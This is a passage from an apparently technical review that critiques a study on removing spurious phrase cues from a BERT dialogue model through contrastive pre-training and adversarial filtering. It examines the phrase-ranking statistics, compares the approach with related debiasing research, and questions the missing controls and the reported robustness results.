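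The assumptions about continuous variables do not hold here, because a phrase is either present or absent. Von Kügelgen and colleagues acknowledge that real data often contain discrete variables and leave this case to future work. But for a single phrase, the main point doesn't depend on continuity. If BERT gave every training text and its debiased version exactly the same vector, deleting the phrase from any of those texts could not change the prediction.

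However, this guarantee covers only the combinations of content and style in the training data. The theorem assumes that practically every combination can occur. If no training request for a museum begins with "I need to", no pair trains BERT to ignore the phrase in museum requests. BERT may generalize from hotels and trains, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. This matters because a phrase is most misleading when it appears with content it didn't accompany in training.

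Deletion can also produce texts that no user would write. Removing "looking for a" from "I am looking for a cheap hotel" leaves "I am cheap hotel". The theorem assumes that both members of a pair are ordinary observations, generated in the same way. Von Kügelgen and colleagues had a similar problem with computer-generated images of objects, because distorting an image's colours produced combinations that the original images never contained. Both images in a pair showed the same kind of object, so the encoder should have preserved that information. But the researchers could reliably identify the kind of object from the representation only when they combined colour distortion with cropping. With either alone, the encoder seemed to rely on other features that the two images shared.

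The theorem also requires the encoder to have exactly as many outputs as there are content variables. BERT's representation has 768 numbers, and nobody knows how many content variables a hotel request contains. When von Kügelgen and colleagues gave their encoder too many outputs, the extra ones encoded some of the style, because this increased the entropy. Finally, the theorem assumes that the loss is minimized perfectly, with unlimited data and negatives, whereas Yang and colleagues used batches of at most 32 pairs and therefore at most 31 negatives per anchor. The theorem explains the goal of the training, but it doesn't show that BERT has discarded the phrases.

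### Fine-tuning can undo the invariance

Even if contrastive pre-training removed every trace of "I need to", fine-tuning could teach BERT to record the phrase again. After pre-training, Yang and colleagues fine-tune the whole of BERT on complete conversations, with entity labels and without debiased versions. If "I need to" predicts "Cambridge" in these conversations, the classification layer can reach a lower loss when the encoder records the phrase. Such a cue probably has plenty of error to reduce, since the systems tested earlier reached an Entity F1 of only about 35 with the full history.

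Yang and colleagues also choose the learning rate and batch size for fine-tuning by performance on validation data. If these data contain the same cues as the training data, as held-back examples usually do, this can favour settings that let BERT relearn those cues.

The invariance may still survive in part. Fine-tuning starts from an encoder that represents hotels and prices more strongly than opening phrases, and it may reach a good solution before the encoder relearns the cue. Developers could make this more likely by freezing BERT and training only the classification layer, or by keeping the contrastive loss during fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues freeze BERT only in a later step, when they train a new classification layer on the examples that remain after removing the easy ones, so freezing preserves only whatever invariance is left by then. Comparing the similarity between full and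 debiased requests before and after fine-tuning would be a simple way to check how much survives.

### Negatives that nearly copy the anchor

The way the system predicts entities may cause a problem with the negatives. Because BERT makes a prediction at every position, a reply of 15 tokens yields 15 training examples with the same dialogue history, each one token longer than the last. If two of them are in the same batch, the debiased version of one becomes a negative for the other, even though they share a history. Yang and colleagues do not discuss this problem, which is inferred from their description of the training examples.

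How often an anchor shares a batch with another example from its own reply depends on how the batches were assembled. If each batch were a random selection of 32 examples from a collection of 50,000 replies, the chance would be only about 1 in 1,600. But if the batches followed the order of the text, most of the negatives would come from the same reply or the one next to it.

Replacing the guesthouse request in the worked example with a near-copy whose similarity to the anchor is 0.79 lowers the probability of the positive from 0.88 to 0.52 and raises the push on this negative from 1.19 to 4.74. If deletion removes the words that distinguish two examples, their debiased versions are identical, and no encoder can give the positive a probability above one half.

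Training would then mainly separate two versions of the same request. The versions differ in how much of the reply is already there, and this difference helps BERT decide whether an entity or an ordinary word comes next, but not which hotel to name. Wang and Liu argue more generally that pushing apart examples with similar meanings can damage features that later tasks need. Random batches can also cause this problem, because two users may both want a moderately priced hotel, and the loss treats their requests as a mismatch.

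Similar negatives can also be valuable. Rethmeier and Augenstein report research where adding negatives improved performance only when they came from the same context, such as the same paragraph. Gao and colleagues paired premises with hypotheses that follow from them, and adding a contradictory hypothesis for each premise as a further negative raised their score from 84.9 to 86.2. In these cases the negative resembles the anchor but means something different, and the encoder must record that difference to tell them apart. But neighbouring positions in one reply contain the same request, so separating them teaches BERT little about what the user wants.

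## How are the phrases to be removed chosen?

Yang and colleagues use statistics of the training data to find phrases that BERT should learn to ignore. They consider only trigrams, which are runs of three consecutive words, and rank them separately by frequency, mutual information with an entity, and Jensen-Shannon divergence. For each ranking, they delete the top 10 per cent and pre-train a separate version of BERT.

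### Three rankings

To rank by frequency, Yang and colleagues count how often each trigram occurs in the training data. This ranking ignores the entities, so a common phrase is deleted even if its presence doesn't make any entity more or less likely.

Mutual information takes the entities into account. For a phrase A and an entity B, Yang and colleagues print the formula

I(A; B) = Σ p(A, B) log [p(A | B) / p(A)]

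Here p(A, B) is the proportion of examples in which the phrase and the entity occur together, p(A) is the proportion that contain the phrase, and p(A | B) is that proportion among examples with the entity. The sum runs over phrases and entities, which would give one number for the whole dataset and no ranking. Their algorithm, however, goes through the phrase-entity pairs one at a time and gives each pair its own score. The most natural reading is that this score is a single term of the sum:

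m(A, B) = p(A, B) log [p(A | B) / p(A)]

The method takes the top 10 per cent of pairs and deletes the phrases in them from every input. If "I need to" is selected because it is paired with "Cambridge", it is also deleted from requests about other places.

Yang and colleagues object that this score considers only cases where the phrase is present. The Jensen-Shannon divergence also uses the cases where it is absent. For each trigram, they divide the training examples into those that contain it and those that do not, and count how often each entity is the correct answer in each group. This gives two distributions over entities, P with the phrase and Q without it. With M as the average of P and Q, the divergence is

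JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(x) log [P(x) / M(x)] + ½ Σ Q(x) log [Q(x) / M(x)]

where the sums run over the entities x. It is zero if the phrase makes no difference to the entities. Its maximum is log 2, about 0.69, when no entity occurs in both groups.

Suppose there are three entities, with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 when the phrase is present and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 when it is absent. The averages are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first sum is 0.6 log(3/2) + 0.4 log(2/3), or 0.081, and the second is 0.2 log(1/2) + 0.8 log(4/3), or 0.092. The divergence is the mean of the two sums, about 0.086 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

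### How the rankings can disagree

The next table uses 1,000 invented requests. The correct entity is "Cambridge" in 300 of them, "centre" in 350 and "Ely" in 350. The phrase "I need to" has the same two distributions as in the calculation above. The mutual information column gives the score of each phrase's best pair.

| Phrase | Requests | Cambridge | centre | Ely | Mutual information | Divergence |
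|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I would like" | 500 | 150 | 175 | 175 | 0 | 0 |
| "I need to" | 250 | 150 | 50 | 50 | 0.104 | 0.086 |
| "in the centre" | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0.021 | 0.316 |

Each ranking puts a different phrase first. "I would like" is the most frequent, although it gives no information about the entity. "I need to" has the highest mutual information because it is both common and associated with "Cambridge". "In the centre" has the highest divergence because it always occurs with the same entity, and divergence compares proportions regardless of how many requests contain the phrase.

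Very rare phrases can score highly on divergence by accident. If a trigram occurs only once, P puts all its probability on one entity. When that entity makes up 5 per cent of the other examples, the divergence is 0.59, close to the maximum. Yang and colleagues mention no minimum count for this ranking, though it gave them more robust models than the other two rankings.

The extra label for ordinary words could also affect the scores, since it is the correct label at most positions in a reply. Yang and colleagues do not say whether they include these positions in the distributions. If they do, "That is all" could have a high divergence because replies to it contain few entities, and that is a good reason for a system to use the phrase.

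The 10 per cent cut-off can also select different numbers of trigrams depending on the ranking. Suppose there are 10,000 trigrams and each occurs with five entities. Ranking by frequency or divergence selects 1,000 trigrams. Ranking by mutual information selects 5,000 of the 50,000 trigram-entity pairs, which may contain between 1,000 and 5,000 different trigrams. Frequent trigrams also account for much more text than rare ones. If one ranking leads to a better model than another, the reason may be how much text it removes rather than which phrases it selects.

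Trigrams also do not correspond to units of meaning. "I need to find a moderately priced hotel" contains six of them, including "moderately priced hotel". If enough users ask for moderately priced hotels, this trigram could be among the most frequent, and deleting it would remove what the user is looking for.

### Phrase statistics in fact-checking

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, had already used the score for single pairs to find cues in FEVER, a dataset for fact-checking. Each FEVER example consists of a claim and a piece of evidence, and the label records whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. A BERT classifier that read only the claims chose the right label for 61.7 per cent of the development examples, against 33.3 per cent for always giving the same answer. To find out why, Schuster and colleagues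 ranked phrases by their local mutual information with each label:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) log [p(l | w) / p(l)]

This equals m(A, B) with the phrase w as A and the label l as B, because p(l | w) / p(l) and p(w | l) / p(w) are the same ratio. They preferred local mutual information to the simpler p(l | w), the proportion of a phrase's occurrences that have the label. That proportion favours rare phrases, because a phrase that occurs once always has a proportion of 1 for some label. In local mutual information, the factor p(w, l) gives such a phrase a low score.

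They applied it to bigrams, or pairs of words. These are some of the highest-ranked:

| Bigram | Label | LMI (millionths) | Share with the label, training | Share with the label, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| did not | refuted | 1,478 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| yet to | refuted | 721 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| to be | refuted | 438 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| united states | supported | 271 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| wyatt earp | insufficient | 96 | 0.42 | does not occur |

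"Did not" ranks above "yet to" because it occurs in about twice as many refuted claims, even though a smaller share of the claims containing it are refuted. Schuster and colleagues attribute the negations to how annotators altered true claims to make false ones.

The shares mean little without the overall frequency of each label. Evidence refutes only about 20 per cent of the training claims, so a claim with "to be" is about two and a half times as likely as usual to be refuted. But 55 per cent of the training claims are supported, so "united states" raises the probability of that label only from 0.55 to 0.64. It leads the ranking for supported claims mainly because it is common. The name of the American lawman Wyatt Earp is on the list for insufficient evidence but does not occur in the development set. The ranking therefore mixes negations that result from the annotators' habits with a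 country and a person that some claims happen to be about.

Deleting "did not" would turn many claims into their opposites. Schuster and colleagues leave the phrases in place and reweight the training examples. For instance, they give more weight to claims that contain "did not" but are not refuted. After reweighting, the share of claims containing "did not" that are refuted falls from 0.83 to 0.35. The phrase by itself then hardly predicts the label, but a model can still use it when comparing the claim with the evidence.

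### Does a strong association make a phrase spurious?

A user who asks for a restaurant in the centre will often receive a reply that contains "centre", which Yang and colleagues found to be the most frequent entity in MultiWOZ. The phrase "in the centre" is strongly associated with this entity because it states which area the user wants, but it would still rank highly as a possible shortcut under both mutual information and divergence. If it is selected, contrastive pre-training pairs "a restaurant in the centre" with "a restaurant" and pushes BERT to ignore the area. Both rankings are more likely to select a phrase when it clearly identifies the entity that the user wants.

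Yang and colleagues judged that most of the frequent phrases carry little meaning. They do not report checking the other two rankings, where meaningful phrases are probably more common, and they leave open how to choose the right words to remove.

Gardner and colleagues would count even "in the centre" as spurious if a model used it by itself, since a user can also ask for a hotel "anywhere but in the centre". On their view, one only has to establish that an association is real. They do so with the statistic

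z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where n is the number of times a word occurs, p̂ is the proportion of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is the proportion expected if the word carried no information, which is one third in SNLI. A word that occurs 10,000 times, 36 per cent of them with one label, has a z of 5.7. A word that occurs ten times, eight of them with one label, has a z of only 3.1. With about 28,000 different words to test in SNLI, Gardner and colleagues set a strict threshold, which works out at about 5, so only the common word would pass.

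Their test finds many words that a ranking by proportion would miss. The words with the highest z for "neutral" in SNLI are "for" and "to". To see whether such words influence a model, Gardner and colleagues gave single words to a version of ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, trained on SNLI. The 50 words with the highest z for a label raised that label's probability by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the 50 words with the lowest z. A single word is a very unnatural input, as they acknowledge, so the effect in complete sentences may differ.

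However, this view does not justify deletion. In Gardner and colleagues' ideal set of film reviews, "amazing" is as common in criticism as in praise, but a reader still needs the word to understand either, and a model that ignores it cannot combine it with other words. They also allow exceptions to their own test. In a grammar task, they had to decide whether a phrase such as "with forks" belongs to the verb or the noun before it. A phrase with "of" after the verb "have" almost always belongs to the noun. They do not regard this association as an artefact, because it follows from English grammar, which they could not have learned from the statistic alone.

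*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) extends the argument from words to phrases. In one example, the training reviews "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. No single word predicts the label, but each pair of words does. A model that memorises "very good" as praise will get "not very good" wrong, so the pair is spurious in the same sense as a single word. The same is true of longer phrases, since further context can nearly always change their meaning. The paper points out that balancing the labels for every combination of words, up to the length of the longest text, would leave a model nothing to learn. With deletion, the equivalent would be to remove the whole request. The definition therefore gives no reason to stop at trigrams, or at 10 per cent of them.

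### Why correlation alone cannot settle it

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, separates two questions that the scores conflate: whether a word predicts the label, and whether changing the word would change the label. In his example, reviewers like pizza, so both "pizza" and "amazing" predict praise in "the pizza was amazing". Replacing "pizza" with "movie" does not change the sentiment, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. If 60 per cent of sentences about pizza are positive and 60 per cent of those about sushi are negative, the name of the dish predicts the label but has no effect on it.

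Conversely, a low score does not show that a word is safe to delete. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of four sentences about a meal: it was delicious, it wasn't delicious, it was disappointing and it wasn't disappointing. Half the sentences with "wasn't" are positive, as are half of those with "delicious", so mutual information and divergence are zero for both words. Yet changing either word reverses the sentiment. This matters most for ranking by frequency, which could remove such a word simply because it is common.

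Eisenstein concludes that correlation is necessary but not sufficient for a word to be a spurious cue, and that identifying one requires knowledge of the task. He also gives a reason to worry more about "pizza" than "amazing". How often people praise pizza can easily differ between sets of reviews, whereas "amazing" would mislead a model in this way only if its meaning changed. On this account, mutual information and divergence can produce a list of candidates, but somebody still has to decide which ones the answer should depend on.

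Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, turn that decision into two probabilities. Let x be a feature of a text, such as a word, and y a label. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing x changes the label of a text that contains x and has label y:

PN(x, y) = p(label after replacing x ≠ y | x is present, label is y)

The probability of sufficiency is the chance that putting x into a text that lacks it, and has another label, changes the label to y:

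PS(x, y) = p(label after inserting x = y | x is absent, label is not y)

They call a feature spurious if its sufficiency is low, and distinguish two kinds. Irrelevant features also have low necessity. For example, replacing the name "Spielberg" in a film review does not change whether the review is favourable. Other spurious features are necessary but not sufficient. A hypothesis often needs the word "not" to contradict its premise, but adding "not" to a sentence does not guarantee a contradiction.

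Joshi and colleagues estimated necessity for three features of natural language inference. They had a language model fill in replacements, then checked by hand whether the label had changed. The estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap between premise and hypothesis, and 0 for punctuation. They used only 20 examples, so the exact values are uncertain, but the gap between punctuation and the other two is large.

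They then tested what happens when a model loses each kind of feature. They used "!!", added to some MultiNLI hypotheses (mostly neutral ones), as the irrelevant feature and word overlap as the necessary one. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on subsets in which the feature no longer predicted the label, then repeatedly removed the directions in its representations from which a linear classifier could recover the feature. Removing "!!" hardly affected accuracy. Largely removing word overlap sharply reduced accuracy on pairs with high overlap but no entailment, where relying on overlap alone gives the wrong answer. This procedure differs from contrastive pre-training, but the result suggests that successfully removing a necessary phrase could also make a dialogue system worse on difficult requests.

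The same test could improve the choice of trigrams. Someone could replace a phrase in a sample of requests and check whether the recorded entity is still a suitable answer. It usually would be after replacing "I need to" with "please help me", but not after replacing "in the centre" with "in the north". Only phrases with low necessity would then be listed for deletion. Joshi and colleagues note that this is expensive because people have to read the altered texts.

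Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, tried to reduce human work. They trained a simple classifier on film reviews and found that it gave more weight to "seagal", an actor's name, than to "failure", so the size of a word's weight could not separate spurious words from genuine ones. For each word, they looked for sentences that used a different word in a very similar context, and compared the labels. "Under the direction of spielberg" and "under the direction of kevin" both come from positive reviews, which suggests that the name makes no difference. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" is positive, but the same phrase with "rare" in place of "refreshing" is negative.

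Wang and Culotta used such comparisons, along with 200 to 300 words that people had labelled as spurious or genuine, to train a second classifier to label further words. Given one spurious and one genuine word chosen at random, the classifier ranks them correctly 66 to 82 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This is useful for sorting a long list of trigrams, but the sorted list would still contain many mistakes.

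### Can a rough choice still help?

Removing some useful phrases along with the spurious ones may be acceptable. Schwartz and Stanovsky similarly concede that although balancing a dataset can't remove every spurious correlation, removing some can help a model generalize. In the dialogue system, fine-tuning may also repair some of the damage by training BERT to use "in the centre" again, though it can restore BERT's reliance on "I need to" in the same way. The user or the system may also mention the area again in words that aren't deleted.

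The FEVER experiment shows how one could weigh the gains from reweighting against the losses. For 239 claim-evidence pairs, Schuster and colleagues wrote a second pair with the same label but a contrary fact, then combined each claim with the other pair's evidence. Every claim now occurs once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it, so its wording alone doesn't reveal the label. Reweighting raised BERT's accuracy on the new pairs from 58.3 to 61.6 per cent, but lowered it on the original development data from 86.2 to 84.6. On a mixture of the two kinds of data, the gain of 3.3 points would outweigh the loss of 1.6 if more than about a third of the claims resembled the new pairs. For ESIM, an older network, the gain was 3.4 points and the loss 4.8, so the proportion would have to be nearly 60 per cent. The same rough criterion can therefore help one model and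 harm another, depending on how much the data change.

Testing whether deletion removes the right information would require checking both what the model ignores and what it still uses. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which change something that should not affect the answer, from sensitivity tests, which make a minimal change that should. Removing "I need to" to see whether the predicted entity changes is an invariance test. A sensitivity test would change "in the centre" to "in the north" and check that the prediction changes accordingly. A system that ignored the whole request would pass every invariance test, so passing them is weak evidence unless the system also passes the sensitivity tests.

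Another useful comparison is between requests where the cue helps and requests where it misleads. Wang and Culotta divide their test data this way, for example by separating positive and negative sentences that contain "spielberg". They found that removing the words most likely to be spurious can raise accuracy on the group where the cue misleads. For the dialogue system, that group would be requests that begin with "I need to" but whose correct answer is not "Cambridge". If deleting the chosen phrases improved the answers to these requests without making the system worse at handling areas and prices, that would be good evidence that the phrases were chosen well.

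The improvement might have little to do with how the phrases were chosen. Yang and colleagues compare their three rankings with each other and with a BERT model that continued its usual training in predicting hidden words. They don't report a control that deletes random trigrams and uses the same contrastive loss. Such a control should delete as much text as the ranking it is compared with, since the rankings may differ in how much they delete. If random deletion worked just as well, the benefit would have to come from contrastive training on shortened texts in general, not from finding the spurious cues.

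## Did the dialogue model become more robust?

Yang and colleagues tested their system on altered requests, on requests with less familiar phrases, on kinds of request missing from the training data, and on two other datasets. Contrastive pre-training raised Entity F1 by 3 to 18 points on all of these tests, but lowered it by about 5 points on the ordinary MultiWOZ test set. Removing easy training examples, a method that uses no pairs, raised the scores by similar amounts, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement came from training BERT to ignore phrases.

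### The versions of the system

The contrastive stage gives BERT extra training on MultiWOZ conversations, which could help regardless of the loss. To control for this, Yang and colleagues also gave their comparison model domain-adaptive pre-training, using BERT's usual task of filling in hidden words, before fine-tuning it to choose entities. If it does worse than the contrastive versions, the reason should be the different pre-training task, not a lack of familiarity with dialogue.

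There are three contrastive versions, one for each way of ranking the trigrams. Two more use adversarial filtering, which repeatedly removes training examples that simple classifiers already get right. One of these two also uses contrastive pre-training. GPT-2 generates the replies in every version. All scores are averages over five runs with different random seeds.

### How adversarial filtering works

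A few entities dominate the replies in MultiWOZ. To make BERT learn more from the rarer ones, Yang and colleagues adapted a filtering algorithm from research on commonsense reasoning. It works as follows:

1. Train a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict the entity from a random 30 per cent of the training examples.
2. Let it predict the entity for the other 70 per cent, and record which predictions are correct.
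3. Do this with 100 classifiers. Each example then receives about 70 predictions.
4. Remove every example for which at least 75 per cent of the predictions were correct.
5. Repeat the whole procedure on the remaining examples. Stop when a round removes fewer than 500 examples, or after 100 rounds.

Yang and colleagues would remove an example if 60 of its 70 predictions were correct, a proportion of 0.86, but keep it if only 40 were correct, a proportion of 0.57. They then freeze BERT so that its representations can't change, replace the classification layer with a new, randomly initialized one, and train this layer on the remaining examples.

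After three rounds, the most frequent entity, "centre", had lost almost 5,000 examples, and the ten most frequent entities were more evenly represented. Yang and colleagues believe this discourages BERT from using shortcuts that lead to the common answers. However, the filter removes not only examples that are easy because of a spurious cue but also those that are easy for a good reason, such as a request for a restaurant "in the centre", which already contains the answer.

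### The tests

Four of the test sets are altered copies of the MultiWOZ test set. Yang and colleagues used the program nlpaug, with its default settings, to change the user's messages by paraphrasing words, deleting words, paraphrasing sentences or inserting sentences. The systems had learned from the original training data.

The researchers also pooled the training and test data and divided them again so that the two parts had fewer phrases in common. They set aside phrases that occur fewer than ten times, then assigned the most frequent 70 per cent of the remaining phrases to training and the other 30 per cent to testing. Each example went to the part that had most of its phrases, or to the training data if there was a tie. This reduced the phrase overlap between training and test data from 82.75 to 51.2 per cent. They then retrained every system on the new training data. A system that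 relies on familiar phrases should do badly on this split because fewer of them appear in the test data.

MultiWOZ conversations fall into domains, such as hotels and trains. Yang and colleagues trained each system on three domains and tested it on a fourth, unseen one. Finally, they trained systems on MultiWOZ and tested them on the SMD dataset, which contains conversations with an in-car assistant, and the SGD dataset, which covers a wide range of services.

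The table gives Entity F1 on all the tests. "Hidden words" is the comparison model, and the next three columns are the contrastive versions.

| Test data | Hidden words | Frequency | Mutual information | Divergence | Filtering alone | Contrastive and filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test set | 36.74 | 32.20 | 31.86 | 31.50 | 31.35 | 30.98 |
| Words paraphrased | 11.33 | 27.85 | 28.84 | 29.15 | 27.22 | 29.89 |
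| Words deleted | 12.67 | 26.66 | 26.98 | 28.13 | 26.51 | 29.28 |
| Sentences paraphrased | 15.01 | 26.44 | 27.14 | 28.95 | 26.04 | 29.20 |
| Sentences inserted | 16.47 | 19.90 | 23.60 | 23.96 | 21.30 | 28.69 |
| Reduced overlap | 15.82 | 20.33 | 21.25 | 26.42 | 20.26 | 29.80 |
| Unseen domain: restaurants | 14.95 | 19.09 | 22.24 | 23.14 | 21.30 | 25.13 |
| Unseen domain: hotels | 5.80 | 12.34 | 14.85 | 18.01 | 15.26 | 23.86 |
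| Unseen domain: attractions | 10.31 | 13.62 | 15.05 | 19.61 | 16.76 | 21.37 |
| Unseen domain: trains | 3.77 | 10.25 | 11.76 | 12.48 | 10.86 | 14.43 |
| SMD | 13.57 | 19.01 | 20.32 | 21.80 | 20.44 | 23.79 |
| SGD | 6.06 | 9.44 | 9.79 | 11.23 | 9.73 | 11.41 |

The comparison model did best on the original test set and worst on every other test. The scores of four existing systems fell just as steeply. SimpleTOD, the best of them, dropped from 35.80 on the original to between 11 and 16 on the altered copies. The version that combines contrastive pre-training with filtering came first on all eleven other tests.

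Chance differences between runs cannot explain most of these gaps. The preprint gives standard deviations for the reduced-overlap test and the tests below it in the table. For the six versions shown, they are below 0.5 points on the reduced-overlap split and in the unseen domains, and at most 0.81 on SMD and SGD. One exception is on SGD, where adding filtering to the divergence version raised the score by only 0.18.

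The three contrastive versions finished in the same order on all eleven tests, with divergence first, mutual information second and frequency last. Yang and colleagues infer that it is important to consider both the presence and the absence of a phrase. The order is reversed on the original test set, though. The divergence ranking may have deleted more text than the others, which could also produce this pattern.

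BLEU, the score for wording, also rose. On requests with paraphrased words, the comparison model scored 10.99 and the divergence version 18.96. But contrastive pre-training does not change GPT-2, which writes everything except the entity names. The difference should therefore come from the names that BERT supplies, since BLEU counts matching runs of words and a wrong name breaks them. Yang and colleagues do not report BLEU for replies that still contain the placeholders. Those scores would show how well GPT-2 itself handles altered requests.

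### How much comes from the pairs?

Averaged over the eleven tests, the divergence version gained 10.65 points over the comparison model, filtering alone gained 8.17 and the combination gained 12.83. These averages are only a rough guide because the tests are very different. If the two remedies solved separate problems, the combination should gain about 18.8 points, the sum of their separate gains. It gained much less, so they seem to correct largely the same errors. Contrastive pre-training adds about 4.7 points to a system that already uses filtering, while filtering adds 2.2 points to the divergence version.

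The frequency version, which follows the original idea of deleting the most frequent phrases, did worse than filtering alone on seven of the eleven tests and was at most 0.63 points ahead on the other four. The divergence version beat filtering alone on all eleven, by 1.4 to 6.2 points, so the pairs may have a benefit beyond filtering if the phrases are chosen well.

Yang and colleagues don't specify which BERT model they froze when they used filtering alone, but the natural candidate is the comparison model. If so, filtering raised the score on paraphrased words from 11.33 to 27.22 without changing BERT's representations. The vectors must then already have contained most of the information needed to handle paraphrased requests, and the first classification layer had used it badly. The contrastive stage, however, is based on the assumption that the encoder has to change.

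Even the gain from filtering may not come from removing easy examples, because the filtered versions also receive an extra round of training with a new classification layer. Removing the same number of examples at random and then training a new layer on the rest could separate the two effects, but Yang and colleagues report no such version.

### The missing controls

The contrastive versions differ from the comparison model in several ways. They use a different loss, they are trained on shortened texts, and the phrases deleted from those texts are the suspected cues. Three more versions would help separate the effects of these differences.

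| Additional version | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Contrastive loss with random trigrams deleted | Whether the choice of phrases matters |
| Contrastive loss with two unedited copies of each text | Whether deleting anything matters |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on full and shortened texts | Whether the contrastive loss matters |

The version with unedited copies is important because the two kinds of pre-training affect different vectors. Filling in hidden words directly trains only the vectors of those words. Contrastive pre-training trains the vector of the marker at the start of the text, which the classification layer uses to choose an entity. Since Gao and colleagues improved sentence vectors with complete copies alone, contrastive pre-training might help BERT with a paraphrased request even if every pair kept "I need to".

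*Debiasing Made State-of-the-art (2023)* shows how random deletion can serve as a control for text classifiers whose training labels come from short lists of seed words, which makes those words very strong cues. Deleting random words from the training texts improved these classifiers, but significantly less when the deletion always spared the seed words, even though this meant deleting only one or two fewer words. Once the seed words were gone, deleting more words at random helped only slightly. Some of the benefit therefore came from training on varied texts, but removing the cues was also important. The proportions could be quite different for dialogue, where nobody knows in advance which phrases are the cues.

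A control also has to delete the same amount of text, as an experiment in *Less is More* (Feng, Qu and Haffari, 2023) illustrates. The researchers asked people to mark which earlier messages in a conversation had directly led to a reply, then removed either those messages or all the others from the input of BlenderBot, an open-ended conversation system. They measured BlenderBot's perplexity on the human reply, which is higher when the model gives the reply a lower probability. In a collection of emotional-support conversations, perplexity was 12.16 with the full history, 12.35 without the relevant messages and 22.65 without the others. BlenderBot seemed to rely much more on the irrelevant messages.

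However, there are more irrelevant messages than relevant ones. When the researchers removed equal numbers of each, the score without the irrelevant messages was only 13.13, and the difference from 12.35 was no longer statistically significant. Judging by a second measure, the similarity between its replies before and after the removal, BlenderBot still appeared to rely more on the irrelevant messages, but by a smaller margin. Similarly, an unmatched comparison between suspected cues and random trigrams could greatly exaggerate how much the choice of phrases matters.

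*On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling (2021)* compares two versions of pre-training with hidden words. One never hides the spurious words, and the other never hides a random set of the same number of words. Both hide the same number of words on average, so any difference in later performance must come from which words are hidden. A similar control for dialogue would delete a random trigram from the same request instead of each trigram originally deleted.

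There is little evidence that hiding common words that carry little information is important. In *DBR*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained BERT to make similar predictions for a text with and without its most influential words. When they stopped hiding the common, uninformative words, accuracy on four test sets designed to expose shortcuts changed by at most 0.3 percentage points. They concluded that hiding such words impairs understanding, but accuracy on one of the four sets fell when they stopped, and the differences are too small to support a conclusion either way. They also do not report a version that hides random words.

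### Do the altered requests test understanding?

The test with deleted words resembles the contrastive training, in which BERT saw many texts with words missing. Fine-tuning the comparison model on shortened requests might have prepared it equally well. But this resemblance can't be the whole explanation, since the divergence version gained more on paraphrased words (17.8 points) than on deleted ones (15.5).

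Yang and colleagues say their debiased systems lost 2 to 3 points on altered requests. This is roughly right for the combined version, which lost between 1.1 and 2.3 points relative to the original test set, but it understates the losses of the others. On requests with inserted sentences, the divergence version lost 7.5 points, filtering alone lost 10.1 and the frequency version lost 12.3.

They also call sentence insertion the most challenging of the four alterations, but this was true only for the debiased versions. It was the easiest for the comparison model and all four existing systems. This may be because insertion leaves the user's original words in place, so a system that relies on familiar phrases can still find them. The contrastive pairs differ only by selected trigrams, so they give BERT little practice at ignoring a whole new sentence.

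The undebiased systems' scores fell by more than half on paraphrased requests, so their answers must depend heavily on the user's words. This is evidence against one explanation of the phrases-only result, that the systems mostly name common entities whatever the user asks, because such a system would have kept its score. The systems don't necessarily depend on phrases such as "I need to", however. Paraphrasing also changes words that carry meaning, and a system that understood only the usual word for something would fail too.

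The debiased versions raise the opposite concern. The combined version scored between 28.7 and 31.0 on the original test set and all four altered copies. It may have learned to use the meaning that survives the alterations, or to pay little attention to what the user writes. Filtering makes the second explanation somewhat less likely, because it removes many examples with the most common entities. But deleting words sometimes removes the area or price that the user wants, which should hurt a system that needs this information, and the combined version lost only 1.7 points. It may have found the information in the system's earlier replies, since the program changed only the user's messages.

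A sensitivity test, which changes the meaning of a request, would distinguish between these explanations. Yang and colleagues report no such test, nor any check that their altered requests kept the original meaning.

### Unfamiliar phrases and the missing training scores

The reduced-overlap split is closer to the method's purpose, because it makes familiar phrases rarer without changing anyone's words. The divergence version scored 26.42 on it, against 15.82 for the comparison model. But the split separates common phrases from rare ones, so the test examples may also involve rarer requests or entities. Yang and colleagues also assign examples one at a time and do not say that they kept conversations together. If parts of one conversation were in both the training and test sets, a system could have trained on the beginning of a conversation it was later tested on.

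The preprint also gives the scores by domain, which the published paper omits. These are Entity F1 scores on the reduced-overlap split.

| Version | Restaurants | Hotels | Attractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden words | 18.04 | 8.68 | 23.16 |
| Frequency | 22.29 | 10.23 | 20.82 |
| Mutual information | 20.80 | 12.91 | 26.05 |
| Divergence | 28.46 | 14.72 | 27.07 |
| Filtering alone | 20.30 | 10.04 | 24.31 |
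| Contrastive and filtering | 27.51 | 22.59 | 40.07 |

Yang and colleagues write that their methods improved performance in all domains, but the frequency version did worse than the comparison model on attractions. The combined version gained much of its lead on hotels and attractions, and did slightly worse than the divergence version on restaurants.

The preprint also has a column headed "Training F1", which its caption describes as the score on the training data. Adding filtering barely changed this score, which was 15.64 for the divergence version and 15.72 for the combined version. These scores do not support the explanation that Yang and colleagues base on them for why the two remedies work well together. They say that the contrastive versions underfit, meaning that they do not learn the training data well enough, and that filtering corrects this.

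The column is also strange because all ten systems scored lower in it than on the test data, though systems normally do better on examples they have learned from. The combined version scored 15.72 against 29.80. The heading may be a mistake, because the column comes after those for restaurants, hotels and attractions, where one would expect the train domain. The published paper contains neither the column nor the explanation based on it. It still describes the two remedies as complementary, but bases this only on the combined scores.

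### What carries over to new domains

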